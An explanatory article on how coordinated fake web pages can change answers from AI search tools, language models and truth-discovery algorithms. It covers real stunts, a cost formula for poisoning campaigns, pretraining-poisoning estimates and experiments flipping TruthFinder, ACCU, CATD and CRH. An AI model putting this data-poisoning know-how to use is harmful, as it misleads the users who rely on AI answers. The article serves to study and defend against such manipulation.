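# How many fake sources it takes to fool an AI system that trusts agreement

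## What is corroboration-based truth-finding, and how can it be faked?

Corroboration-based truth-finding means accepting a claim when many sources state it and doubting it when only one or none does. Many AI systems work roughly this way. An AI search tool reads a handful of web pages and summarizes them, and a language model learns facts from text that repeats the well-known ones many times. But agreement is good evidence only if the sources reached it separately, and one person can fake that by writing under several names. The practical questions are how many fake pages that person needs to change an AI system's answer, and how much those pages cost.

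In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain got several AI systems to repeat a made-up ranking by publishing one page. He spent 20 minutes writing "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for his personal website. The article ranked reporters by their results at a South Dakota championship that does not exist, with Germain in first place. According to his account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), Google's Gemini app repeated the ranking less than 24 hours later when he asked about it, as did ChatGPT and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not. Some answers included a note that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line denying that it was satire, and for a while the answers presented the ranking more seriously.

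One page was enough because no other page on the subject existed. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's figures for search interest in the topic were a flat line. A single page can easily dominate a topic that nobody else has written about, which is called a data void. Claude's good result is hard to interpret because, as Gizmodo's reporter acknowledged, Claude might have been more discerning or might just have been slower to pick up the page.

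The same trick failed a little later, when Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself on top and the AI answer still named Germain as champion. In Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guessed that this was because his own page had by then been joined by his BBC article about the stunt and a few blog posts. If he is right, the BBC article counted as support for the ranking even though it called the ranking false. One failed attempt and a guess are weak evidence, but they suggest that the second person to plant a false claim has a harder job than the first.

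Other researchers have had success similar to Germain's. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) posted articles about an invented concept on public platforms, and eight of the ten AI search services they monitored cited the articles within seven days.

### How outside text gets into an answer

Text from the web reaches an AI system's answer either through retrieval, while the system is answering, or through pretraining, months before.

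Retrieval starts with the user's question. The system turns it into one or more search queries and runs them against an index, a stored catalogue of web pages. A ranking program orders the matches, and the model writes its answer from the top-k, the k highest-ranked pages, where k is a fixed number such as five or ten. In its guide for website owners, Google calls this process retrieval-augmented generation and describes an additional step, query fan-out, in which the model generates several related queries at once. A question about a weedy lawn might also trigger searches for herbicides and for ways to prevent weeds, so the final pages can come from several result lists. Google wrote in *AI Overviews*, a blog post of May 2024, that the feature shows only information "backed up by top web results", but for the hot-dog question those results came from Germain.

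Pretraining is the stage at which a model first learns from text. A program called a crawler downloads web pages in bulk. Software strips out menus and other clutter, and filters discard pages that look like duplicates, spam or poor writing. The model trains on what is left and stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the pages don't need to be online when a user asks a question. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented model pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments). For the larger version, pretraining and the two shorter stages after it took about 47 days.

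The hot-dog article showed up in answers within a day, so it came in through retrieval, because no one retrains a large model overnight. This makes it a retrieval-time attack, in which someone plants material for a system to find and read while it answers a question, even though the title of the Schneier post refers to training data. In a pretraining-time attack, someone plants material so that it ends up in the text from which a model first learns. The same fake page could in principle serve for both.

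### The terms, with one example

Suppose that a footbridge in a small town opened in 1931, and that somebody wants AI systems to answer 1913.

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "The footbridge opened in 1931." A *source* is a page, account or document that states a claim, such as the town council's page about the bridge. *Honest support* is the number of genuine sources that state the true answer to a question. If the council's page, a local newspaper and a register of historic bridges all correctly give 1931, honest support is three. A *fake source* is a page, account or document that an attacker makes to look like an independent source, such as a local-history blog that gives 1913.

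*Prominence* means how much genuine material exists on a topic and how much a model has already learned about it. The Brooklyn Bridge is very prominent, and the footbridge is barely prominent at all. Prominence and honest support usually rise together, but a prominent topic can have little honest support for a particular fact. If a film star has a million pages and only two give the right birthplace, the honest support for that birthplace is two.

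The *flip number* is the smallest number of coordinated fake sources that changes a system's answer from true to false. If the system correctly answers 1931 when there are four fake blogs but answers 1913 when there are five, the flip number is five. Experimenters more often report an *attack success rate*, the share of test questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. If an attacker plants five fake pages about each of 100 footbridges and the system gives the attacker's date for 60 of them, the success rate is 60%.

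Each question has its own flip number. If the system answers every question in a batch correctly before the attack, the success rate for a fixed number of fakes is the share of questions whose flip number is no higher than that. A 60% success rate with five fakes would then mean that 60 of the 100 bridges had a flip number of five or lower. If the system already had 20 of the dates wrong, the attack would look more effective than it was.

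### Published, read and counted

"It took five fake pages" can mean that the attacker published five, that five reached the system, or that the system counted five separate sources, and these numbers can differ widely.

Liu and colleagues tested publishing and reaching by posting 27 articles on nine platforms, covering an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion topic. Over the following week they collected 1,004 answers from the ten AI search services, and 17.5% cited at least one of the articles. Placement mattered a great deal. In another test, 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site received no citations within a week. This seems at odds with Germain's result, since he also used his own website, which he said had little traffic. Perhaps a working journalist's site has a standing with search engines that the researchers' site lacked, but neither test could show this.

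Even a page that reaches the system may not visibly affect the answer. Liu and colleagues hid distinctive phrases and figures in their articles to recognise borrowed material. For the invented product, once a service had begun citing the articles, 36.4% of its answers cited them but only 4.7% contained one of the planted details. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the cited page shaped the answer.

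Sources are independent if they gathered their information separately, and newsrooms that insist on two sources mean two independent ones. Many web pages fall short of this standard for innocent reasons. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used a program to detect near-identical text in 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. The 37,705 linked articles fell into 12,243 groups, so counting each article as a source gives about three times as many sources as counting each group.

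The number of sources a system credits can differ from both figures. Metales and colleagues gave a small language model, Llama 3.2, false claims about invented people. The model accepted 6% of the claims when it saw one report, none when it saw three identical reports under one outlet's name, and 71% when it saw the same three reports under three outlets' names.

### What a fake consensus costs

The cost of an attack follows from three numbers. Let n be the number of fake sources that must get through to change the answer, s the share of published ones that do get through, and c the price of each. Then

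cost = (n ÷ s) × c.

If five fakes must get through (n = 5), one in ten does (s = 0.1), and each costs $2, the attacker publishes 50 and pays $100. Both n and s must use the same definition of "get through". If the system merges copies, n counts only the sources it treats as independent, and s must account for the copies it discards.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the first part of this formula, n ÷ s, to pretraining. Here s is the inclusion probability (p in the paper), the chance that planted material survives crawling and filtering and enters a training set. The attacker posts comments on other people's web pages. Of 181,857 pages sampled from a public web crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages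 containing them then passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set, the number that earlier work found sufficient to plant a hidden behaviour, would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

That figure depends on what counts as a try. Most of the 190,000 pages have no comment section, and a program can skip those at almost no cost. Comments get through on about 4% of the pages that do have one, so the attacker needs only about 6,300 of those pages. Both counts are correct, but 190,000 should be multiplied by the price of visiting a page and 6,300 by the price of posting a comment. Using the wrong price makes the total cost wrong by a factor of about 30.

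For retrieval, Liu and colleagues bought a real campaign from a vendor of "generative engine optimization", the business of getting clients mentioned in AI answers. The vendor charged $14 and delivered 13 public posts about an invented research technique within 28 minutes, or about $1.08 a post. Within the hour, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up terms. With n at one and s at one in thirteen, the formula gives the same $14. This was a single purchase, on a topic with no honest support, so it marks the bottom of the price range.

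The formula treats s as fixed, but it probably isn't. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of posts on one platform from 1 to 20, citations rose a little over fivefold, from 24 to 128. This comparison is loose because they used a different invented topic at each volume. Top-k retrieval also sets a limit, since a model that reads ten pages can read at most ten fakes. Search companies also try to lower s. Google's spam policy now covers attempts to manipulate AI-written responses in Search. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, dates this clarification to 15 May 2026 and says it added no new rules.

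The price c of a fake source has been falling. The reporter Justin Elliott nearly took a real company's fictional website at face value while finishing a story. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), he wrote that fakes which once took considerable effort "can now be churned out pretty much instantly". Most of the remaining price is for the account and the placement.

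An attacker can estimate s and c with a small trial. The flip number, n, is harder to estimate because it may depend on how many honest sources already support the fact. Germain told his interviewer that AI is reliable on Plato's big ideas because "there's a million sources and they all say the same thing". He assumes that n rises with honest support. That would be true if a system took a plain majority vote over every page on the web. If H honest pages supported a fact, an attacker would need H + 1 fakes, which almost no one could produce for a famous fact. But if a system reads only its top ten pages, the other 999,990 pages on Plato help only if they keep the fakes out of those ten. Once read, a handful of fakes might also do as much damage to a famous fact as to an obscure one. The hot-dog test covers only the case where honest support is zero, and there the flip number is one. We still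 need to know whether the flip number stays constant, grows in proportion, or grows in some other way as honest support increases.

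## How much should agreement between sources count?

Agreement is evidence because sources that work separately and are usually right seldom all make the same mistake. The French mathematician Condorcet made this idea precise in 1785 with what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose each juror chooses between two answers independently of the others and is right with probability p. If p is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and that probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. With p = 0.8, the majority is right 89.6% of the time on a jury of three and 94.2% on a jury of five. If p is below one half, extra jurors make the majority less likely to be right.

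A fake source is like a juror who is always wrong on the question under attack. A jury's average reliability doesn't show how much harm such a juror does, because the harm also depends on how errors are distributed among the jurors. *More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on jury theorems, illustrates this with three jurors whose reliabilities average 0.7. If all three are at 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If two never err and the third is right one time in ten, the majority is always right. An uneven distribution can also help an attacker, because a few fakes barely change the average reliability of sources across the web but may be most of what a system reads.

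### Treating every source as a separate witness

The jury theorem gives the reliability of a voting rule before anyone has voted. A reader who already has the reports needs Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by a *likelihood ratio* for each piece of evidence. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

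Take the footbridge that opened in 1931 and the attacker who wants the answer 1913. Suppose the reader considers only those two years and believes that every source is independent and right with probability p. Each page that gives 1931 multiplies the odds of 1931 by p/(1 − p), and each page that gives 1913 divides them by the same amount. With h honest sources and k fakes that the reader cannot tell apart, the natural logarithm of the odds is

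L = L0 + (h − k) ln(p/(1 − p)),

where L0 is the logarithm of the odds before the reader has seen any page. The answer flips when L falls below zero, that is, when

k > h + L0 ÷ ln(p/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.8, each page changes the odds by a factor of four. If the reader starts at 20 to 1 in favour of 1931, the last term is ln 20 ÷ ln 4, or about 2.16, so the fakes must outnumber the honest sources by at least three. Five fakes are enough against two honest sources, and 53 are enough against 50.

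For this reader, then, the flip number rises by one with every honest source, much as it would in a plain majority vote. Prior confidence adds surprisingly little protection. Odds of a million to one raise the required lead from three fakes to only ten, because ten pages at a factor of four each already come to more than a million. Trust in sources works against the reader: at p = 0.95 a lead of two is enough, while at p = 0.6 the attacker needs a lead of eight. (The reader also has to get p from somewhere, and truth-discovery algorithms try to estimate it from the pattern of agreement itself.)

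Agreement counts for even more when there are more than two possible answers. If a mistaken source could give any of 99 wrong years with equal probability, two sources would rarely give the same wrong year by accident. Each page then changes the odds between 1931 and 1913 by a factor of 396 instead of four, and a lead of one fake is enough. In practice, honest mistakes do cluster, and people can easily get 1913 by swapping two digits. Still, the less likely a detail is to arise by honest mistake, the more a naive reader will believe several pages that share it.

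### Sources with something in common

All of this fails if the sources share a cause. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) explains that there is little point in adding voters whose votes are highly correlated, since they will vote the same way.

Statisticians who run surveys have a formula for the loss. Let r be the correlation between any two sources, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they always agree. The effective number of sources is

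n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of n unrelated reports, each with variance v, has variance v/n. A correlation of r between the reports multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so n correlated reports are only as precise as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) unrelated ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r. With r = 0.2, ten sources are equivalent to 3.6 unrelated ones, a hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and adding more never brings the total above five.

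As a rule of thumb, the flip condition can use effective numbers of sources instead of raw counts. With p still at 0.8, prior odds still at 20 to 1, and r = 0.2 within each camp, it takes 14 fakes instead of five to flip the reader's answer against two honest sources, and 55 against four. No number of fakes is enough against six, because six honest sources count as three, the prior adds 2.16, and the fakes can never count as more than five. A reader who discounts agreement in this way can therefore be safe from any number of fakes with only a handful of honest sources, at least if the true answer starts with some advantage.

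The weak point is r, since one correlation figure leaves a lot open. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews work by Kaniovski, who showed that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. Two large crowds, both with p = 0.8 and r = 0.2, show how different:

- In the first crowd, each source copies a common leader with probability 0.447 and otherwise judges for itself. Two sources both copy with probability 0.447², which is 0.2, and that is their correlation. When the leader is wrong, only 44% of the crowd is right, so the majority is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single source.
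- In the second crowd, everyone judges independently on four questions out of five and repeats one source's answer on the fifth. The majority is right 96% of the time.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, makes translations of this kind, from an opinion leader's influence on voters to covariance and correlation.

Errors can also be negatively correlated, which means that two sources tend to err in different places and rarely share a mistake. Agreement between such sources counts for more than agreement between independent ones. An example is when a local paper that is eager to catch the town council in an error gives the same opening year as the council.

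### When unanimity becomes suspicious

A reader worried about fakes is less concerned with average correlation than with the possibility that one person wrote everything. Suppose the reader allows a 1% chance that all k agreeing reports come from a single bloc, which would say the same thing whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise the sources are independent, with reliability p. The likelihood ratio for the claim is then

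(0.99 × p^k + 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × (1 − p)^k + 0.01).

With p = 0.8 the results are:

| Agreeing reports | Ratio if surely independent | Ratio with a 1% chance of a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 | 256 | 36 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 22 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 12 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 2 |

The ratio peaks at four reports and then falls. Twenty independent sources that are each 80% reliable would all give the true answer only 1.2% of the time, so twenty sources that all agree are about as likely to be a bloc as to be independent sources reporting the truth.

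An attacker can therefore use too many fakes against this reader. If no honest page mentions the footbridge and the reader starts at 20 to 1 against 1913, three to seven fakes flip the answer, but eight do not. If the reader starts at 40 to 1 against, no number of fakes will flip it. The term "flip number" could be misread as a threshold above which an attack always works.

The calculation assumes that the reader has only the k reports and that they all agree. A single dissenting page rules out a bloc that includes every source. Nine reports against one would then bring the ratio back to 65,536, so an honest objection would make the nine fakes more convincing. That is absurd, and a better model would allow for blocs that include only some of the sources. The result also depends on p. Unanimity is normal for facts that almost nobody gets wrong, so agreement among a million pages on Plato is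 not in itself a reason to distrust them. At p = 0.99, twenty agreeing reports still have a ratio of about 82.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied the same effect in police line-ups. Drawing on experiments, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They added a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses, below 95%, and falls as more witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant was acquitted if every judge found him guilty.

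Gunn and colleagues allow for deliberate as well as accidental bias, but they assume that a biased line-up is equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. Their example of a Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy shows what changes without that kind of assumption. Contaminated pots tend to test as British, so if 80% of them really are British, a long run of positive tests leaves the probability of British origin at 80%, not 50%. The same reasoning applies to blocs of web pages. News agencies also create blocs, mostly around true reports, so a large group of matching articles can still favour the claim. But if the blocs on a subject are mostly campaigns for false claims, a large enough group of matching pages is evidence against the claim.

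### Whether a copy adds anything

So far the reader has only suspected that sources depend on each other, but philosophers have argued about what to do when the reader knows they do. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether counting the other experts on each side helps. Its main example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. More followers add no evidence, even though each one is exactly as reliable as the guru.

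The argument rests on Bayes' rule. Once the reader knows that source X asserts a claim, agreement from source Y multiplies the odds by

P(Y agrees, given that X asserts it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X asserts it and it is false).

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y repeats only 40% of X's claims, as long as Y repeats true and false claims equally often. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right, either because Y investigated separately or because Y checked X's reasons and might have rejected them.

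Barnett's *Belief Dependence* calculates how much agreement should count, using the example of students in a logic exam. Beth is right five times out of six, so her answer alone justifies a confidence of 0.83. If Chad is equally reliable and works independently, his agreement raises that to 0.96. If he simply copies Beth, confidence stays at 0.83. If he copies her but catches half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, his agreement doubles the odds that the answer is right from 5:1 to 10:1, which raises confidence to 0.91.

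Sources can also be dependent without copying each other. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which they always apply correctly. Even if they have never met, their verdicts count as one, because anyone who knows one verdict can predict the rest. Similarly, local-history sites that each look up the bridge in the same faulty register will all make the same mistake, even though they are honest and have not read each other.

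The philosopher David Coady objects that followers choose whom to follow. In *When experts disagree* (2007), he rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and gives a qualified defence of relying on the number of experts who agree. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record repeat the forecast, their agreement is a reason to believe it, because people who cannot predict the weather may still be good judges of forecasters. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book, finds this persuasive for climate science. Most climate scientists rely on colleagues for most of what they believe, but they are well placed to know which colleagues to trust.

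Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify what the reader already knew. If Chad might have judged Beth unreliable and refused to copy her, the fact that he copied her is evidence that she is reliable. If the reader already knew that Chad trusts her, the copied answer adds nothing further, as Barnett points out. Coady is therefore right about a newspaper that picks carefully among agency reports, and Goldman is right about a website that republishes everything. Fake sources are like the guru's followers, because the attacker's second page would have supported the first whether or not the bridge opened in 1913.

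From the outside, these cases are hard to tell apart. John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that a reader who has no evidence of dependence may assume that there is none. Goldman replied that people who work in one field are very often influenced by the same third party, so independence is a poor default assumption. It is even worse on the web, where news articles alone are often near-copies of each other. Experiments can test whether language models assume independence by default.

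Coady extends his defence to rumours. People tend not to repeat what they find implausible, so a widespread rumour is one that many people have found plausible. Alexandra accepts this for workplaces, where studies find that rumours tend to be accurate and become more so as they circulate. Listeners there care about the truth, some have relevant information, and everyone knows who is unreliable. Without those conditions, a rumour can spread simply because it fits what a group already believes, as the blood libel against Jews did in medieval Europe. A set of pages by one author differs from both cases because no second person decided whether the claim was worth repeating.

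### What silence is worth

Honest sources can also count against a claim by not mentioning it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has analysed the inference "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, he gives the easy case of the Eiffel Tower, where anyone who hasn't heard that it collapsed can assume it is still standing. He also describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but the change had received relatively little news coverage.

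Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list Goldberg's conditions. A source must cover the subject, it must do so reliably, enough time must have passed for a report to appear, the source must have stayed silent, and the reader must be in a position to notice a report.

How strongly silence counts against an event depends on how many sources would have reported it. If 20 outlets would each report an event with probability 0.2 if it happened, independently of each other, and never if it didn't, the probability that all 20 stay silent about a real event is 0.8^20, or about 0.01. Their silence therefore divides the odds of the event by about 87, and a reader who started at even odds should give it a 1% chance. With only two such outlets, the probability of silence is 0.64, and the same reader should still give the event a 39% chance. If no outlet covers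 the subject, the reader should stay at 50%.

Independence also matters when sources are silent. If all 20 outlets rely on one agency that reports such events with probability 0.2, there is a 0.8 probability that none of them will report an event that happened, so their silence is almost no evidence that the event didn't happen.

In the earlier calculation, where each fake changed the odds by a factor of four, the silence of 20 independent outlets offsets about three fakes, and the silence of 100 offsets about 16. Prominence can therefore raise the flip number in a second way. A false report that the Brooklyn Bridge has closed for good has to overcome the silence of every newspaper in New York, while the same report about the footbridge has to overcome the silence of perhaps one local paper.

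The protection covers events better than details. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, applies Goldberg's idea to scientific claims and finds that it supports the broad outlines of what the public hears about, but not the fine points. Suppose a video claims that the standard estimate of how far the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles has moved from 2.5–4 degrees to 2.45–3.98. A layperson can't dismiss the claim by reasoning that the news would have reported it, because news outlets would not report so small a change. The same may be true of a film star's birthplace, since few outlets would correct a wrong town even though the star is famous.

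An AI system also has to detect silence before it can use it as evidence. A search returns pages that match the query, so it leaves out the newspapers that never reported the closure of the Brooklyn Bridge. A model that reads only the top ten results may find ten pages reporting the closure and no sign of how many outlets would have reported it if it were true.

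## How many fake sources defeat a truth-discovery algorithm?

The Bayesian reader in the footbridge example had to know in advance how reliable each source was. Truth-discovery algorithms, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) review in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, estimate that reliability by treating a claim as credible if trusted sources state it, and a source as trustworthy if its claims are credible. The algorithm starts by giving every source the same trust, scores the claims, uses those scores to update the trust in each source, and repeats until the values barely change.

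Nobody gives the algorithm any correct answers, so at the start it can rely only on agreement among sources. If honest sources are in the majority on most questions, they end up with the most trust. With enough fake sources, an attacker can get that trust instead.

### TruthFinder step by step

Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published TruthFinder, one of the first of these algorithms, in 2007. It keeps a trust score t for each source and a confidence score s for each claim, both between 0 and 1. Each round has five steps:

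1. Turn each source's trust into a weight, τ = −ln(1 − t). Trust of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.3, and trust of 0.99 gives 4.6.
2. For each claim, add up the weights of the sources that state it. Call the sum σ.
3. Adjust σ for other claims about the same thing. A nearly identical claim raises it and a conflicting one lowers it, in proportion to the other claim's own σ.
4. Turn the result into a confidence score, s = 1/(1 + e^(−0.3σ)).
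5. Set each source's trust to the average confidence of all the claims it makes.

The first step uses a logarithm because the algorithm assumes that sources err independently. The probability that every source behind a claim is wrong is then the product of their (1 − t) values, and adding the logarithms of those values is equivalent to multiplying them. The 0.3 in step 4 is a dampening factor that makes some allowance for sources that are not independent.

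Suppose two honest sources and two fake blogs cover a small town:

| Source | Footbridge | Church | Mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town council | 1931 | 1874 | 1802 |
| Newspaper | 1931 | 1874 | – |
| Blog A (fake) | 1913 | – | – |
| Blog B (fake) | 1913 | – | – |

This example starts every source at a trust of 0.9 and leaves out step 3 for simplicity. In the first round, each claim with two sources gets a confidence of 0.80, and the mill date, with one source, gets 0.67. The newspaper and both blogs therefore have a trust of 0.80, but the mill date lowers the council's average to 0.75. In the second round, 1913 scores 0.72 and 1931 scores 0.71, so the answer flips to 1913. It keeps a small lead as the scores settle at about 0.654 for 1913 and 0.646 for 1931. With only one blog, 1931 would have won, so the flip number is two, the same as the honest support.

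The council's side lost the tie because the council had also published a fact that no other source confirmed. The blogs had no unconfirmed claims, because they published only the lie they agreed on.

### How ACCU, CRH and CATD weight their sources

Three later algorithms run similar loops with different weights. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), introduced ACCU, which gives a source with estimated accuracy A a weight of

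ln(nA/(1 − A)),

where n is the number of possible wrong answers. This is the Bayesian rule for independent sources, with an estimated reliability in place of a known one. ACCU turns the totals for all the competing answers into probabilities, whereas TruthFinder's basic confidence formula, as Dong and colleagues point out, ignores sources that vote for something else. ACCU's weights can also be negative. On a yes-or-no question, a source that is wrong more than half the time counts against whatever it states.

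*Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2014) introduced CRH. Its basic formula weights each source by minus the logarithm of its share of all sources' total error. Sources responsible for 10%, 30% and 60% of the error get weights of 2.3, 1.2 and 0.5. In the paper's example, three databases list the cities and heights of five people. Two list Joe's city as New York and one lists it as Washington. CRH correctly picks Washington because that database has the best record on the other entries.

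A short record makes accuracy hard to estimate, since a source with one correct claim looks perfect. CATD, which Li, Li and colleagues introduced in *A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data* (2014), handles this by calculating a 95% confidence interval for each source's error variance and using the upper end, which is the largest value the data plausibly allow. In an example with four sources, one with 200 claims gets 94% of the total weight, while one with two claims and the same measured error gets 3%. This weighting ought to help against newly created fakes, but the method assumes that sources don't copy each other and that "none of the sources make errors on purpose".

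### A threshold close to the honest support

Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, attacked all four algorithms with coordinated fakes. They conclude that the flip number is approximately

a × h,

where h is the number of honest sources that give the correct answer in its most common form, and a is a constant for each algorithm. The constant is about 1 for TruthFinder, ACCU and CATD. For CRH it is 1 plus 1/ln(number of questions), or about 1.14 with a thousand questions.

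Honest sources don't all write an answer the same way, and h counts only those that use the most common form. If four bookstores list an author as "Timothy J O'Leary" and three as "O'Leary, Timothy J.", h is four, not seven. An attacker can avoid this split by using one spelling in all the fake sources.

The first test used the Book-Author dataset, in which 895 online bookstores list the authors of 1,265 books. The correct authors are known for 100 of the books, and these had a median h of 4. For each of them, the researchers added fakes that all gave the same wrong author. The table shows the share of the 100 books on which each algorithm was right:

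| Fakes per book | TruthFinder | ACCU | CATD | CRH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The formula predicts a collapse at three to five fakes. TruthFinder's results fit this well, but CRH withstood more fakes than predicted. The formula also seems to overestimate how many fakes it takes to overturn well-supported books. A tenth of the books had an h of about 18 or more, so ten fakes should not have overturned them, yet TruthFinder ended up right on only one book in a hundred. Either TruthFinder had the well-supported books wrong before the fakes were added, which seems unlikely, or the constant for those books was well below one.

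The second dataset was a sentiment task. Eighty-five paid workers had labelled 1,000 items as positive or negative, with about 20 labels per item, and the median h was 14:

| Fakes per item | TruthFinder | ACCU | CATD | CRH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.997 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| 5 | 0.557 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.951 |
| 10 | 0.494 | 0 | 0 | 0.951 |
| 20 | 0.482 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

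Here the formula predicts a collapse at 14 to 20 fake sources. Maguluri and colleagues report a result within 30% of the prediction, but this is true only of CRH. ACCU and CATD had already failed completely at ten fake sources.

Honest mistakes probably explain much of the gap. If 14 of 20 workers answer a two-way question correctly, the other six have voted for the attacker's answer, and nine fakes make it 15 votes to 14. The formula leaves those six out. For two-way questions, the correct answer's lead is therefore a better guide to the number of fakes needed than its vote total. The omission hardly matters when there are many possible wrong answers, because honest mistakes are spread across them.

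A second version of the Book-Author attack shows how much depends on coordination. This time each fake gave a different wrong author. All four algorithms scored the same with ten fakes as with one: 0.53 for TruthFinder and ACCU, 0.55 for CATD and 0.58 for CRH. Ten fakes telling one lie had cut TruthFinder to 0.01, while ten fakes telling ten lies did nothing, since each lie had only one vote. (The sentiment task can't repeat this comparison because it has only one wrong answer.)

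### Why the loop first defends and then amplifies

On the sentiment task, ACCU became more accurate as fake sources were added. It reached a perfect score with five fakes and then dropped to zero with ten, and the same weights can produce both results.

With five fakes, honest workers still win most items. The fakes lose almost every time, so their estimated accuracy falls, say to 5%. On a two-way question, that gives each fake a weight of ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.9, while an honest worker who is right 70% of the time has a weight of +0.85. Because the fakes' weight is negative, the algorithm counts their votes as evidence for the opposite answer. When all five vote for the wrong answer, they add as much weight to the correct one as 17 honest workers.

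With ten fakes, the false answer wins on most items in the early rounds. The algorithm then estimates that the fakes are right nearly every time and gives them a weight of +2.9. It estimates that honest workers are right only 30% of the time and gives them a weight of −0.85. Because this weight is negative, honest workers' votes count against the answers they gave, and the false answer wins even on items where all 20 of them agree. Under plain majority voting, ten fakes can't outvote 20 honest workers who agree.

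Maguluri and colleagues measured the effect of the weights by replacing them with plain majority voting. With one to five fakes, ACCU, CATD and CRH beat majority voting by 4 to 26 percentage points. With ten, ACCU and CATD were 29 points worse than majority voting. Only TruthFinder amplified the lie even with few fakes. It reduces trust slowly. In the footbridge example, a single outvoted blog still has a confidence of 0.58 after two rounds.

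The weights invert only if the fakes win on many questions, and the sentiment attack targeted nearly every question. An attacker who wants to change only the date of one footbridge can't damage the honest sources' record on other questions, so the flip number might be much higher. In the CATD example, the source with 200 claims outweighs 32 newcomers that have two claims each and the same measured error. But the Book-Author attack targeted only 100 of 1,265 books and still succeeded with five to ten fakes, so a good record on other questions may not protect much.

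### Catching copies by their shared mistakes

False stories also spread without an attacker. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma et al., 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time. To avoid counting copied claims as separate votes, Dong and colleagues look for sources that make the same mistakes. Two accurate sources will agree on many true answers without copying, but they will rarely choose the same wrong answer independently.

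Suppose independent sources are wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. Under the paper's formula, each true answer two sources share multiplies the odds that one copied the other by 1.2, each false answer they share multiplies them by 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

For example, two local-history sites might cover the same 12 dates and agree on ten of them, with starting odds of 1 to 4 that one copied from the other. If all ten matching dates are right, the probability of copying is about 6%. If two of the ten are wrong, the odds are about 7,000 to 1 in favour of copying. The algorithm then weights the second site's vote by the probability that the site did its own research.

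Detecting copies helped on an earlier version of the bookstore data. Plain voting was right on 71 of 100 test books. Estimating accuracy alone raised that to 79, detecting copies alone to 83, and doing both to 87. In simulations with many copiers, estimating accuracy without detecting copies did worse than plain voting. The version of ACCU that Maguluri and colleagues attacked had no copy detection, so the full 2009 method may withstand more than their results suggest.

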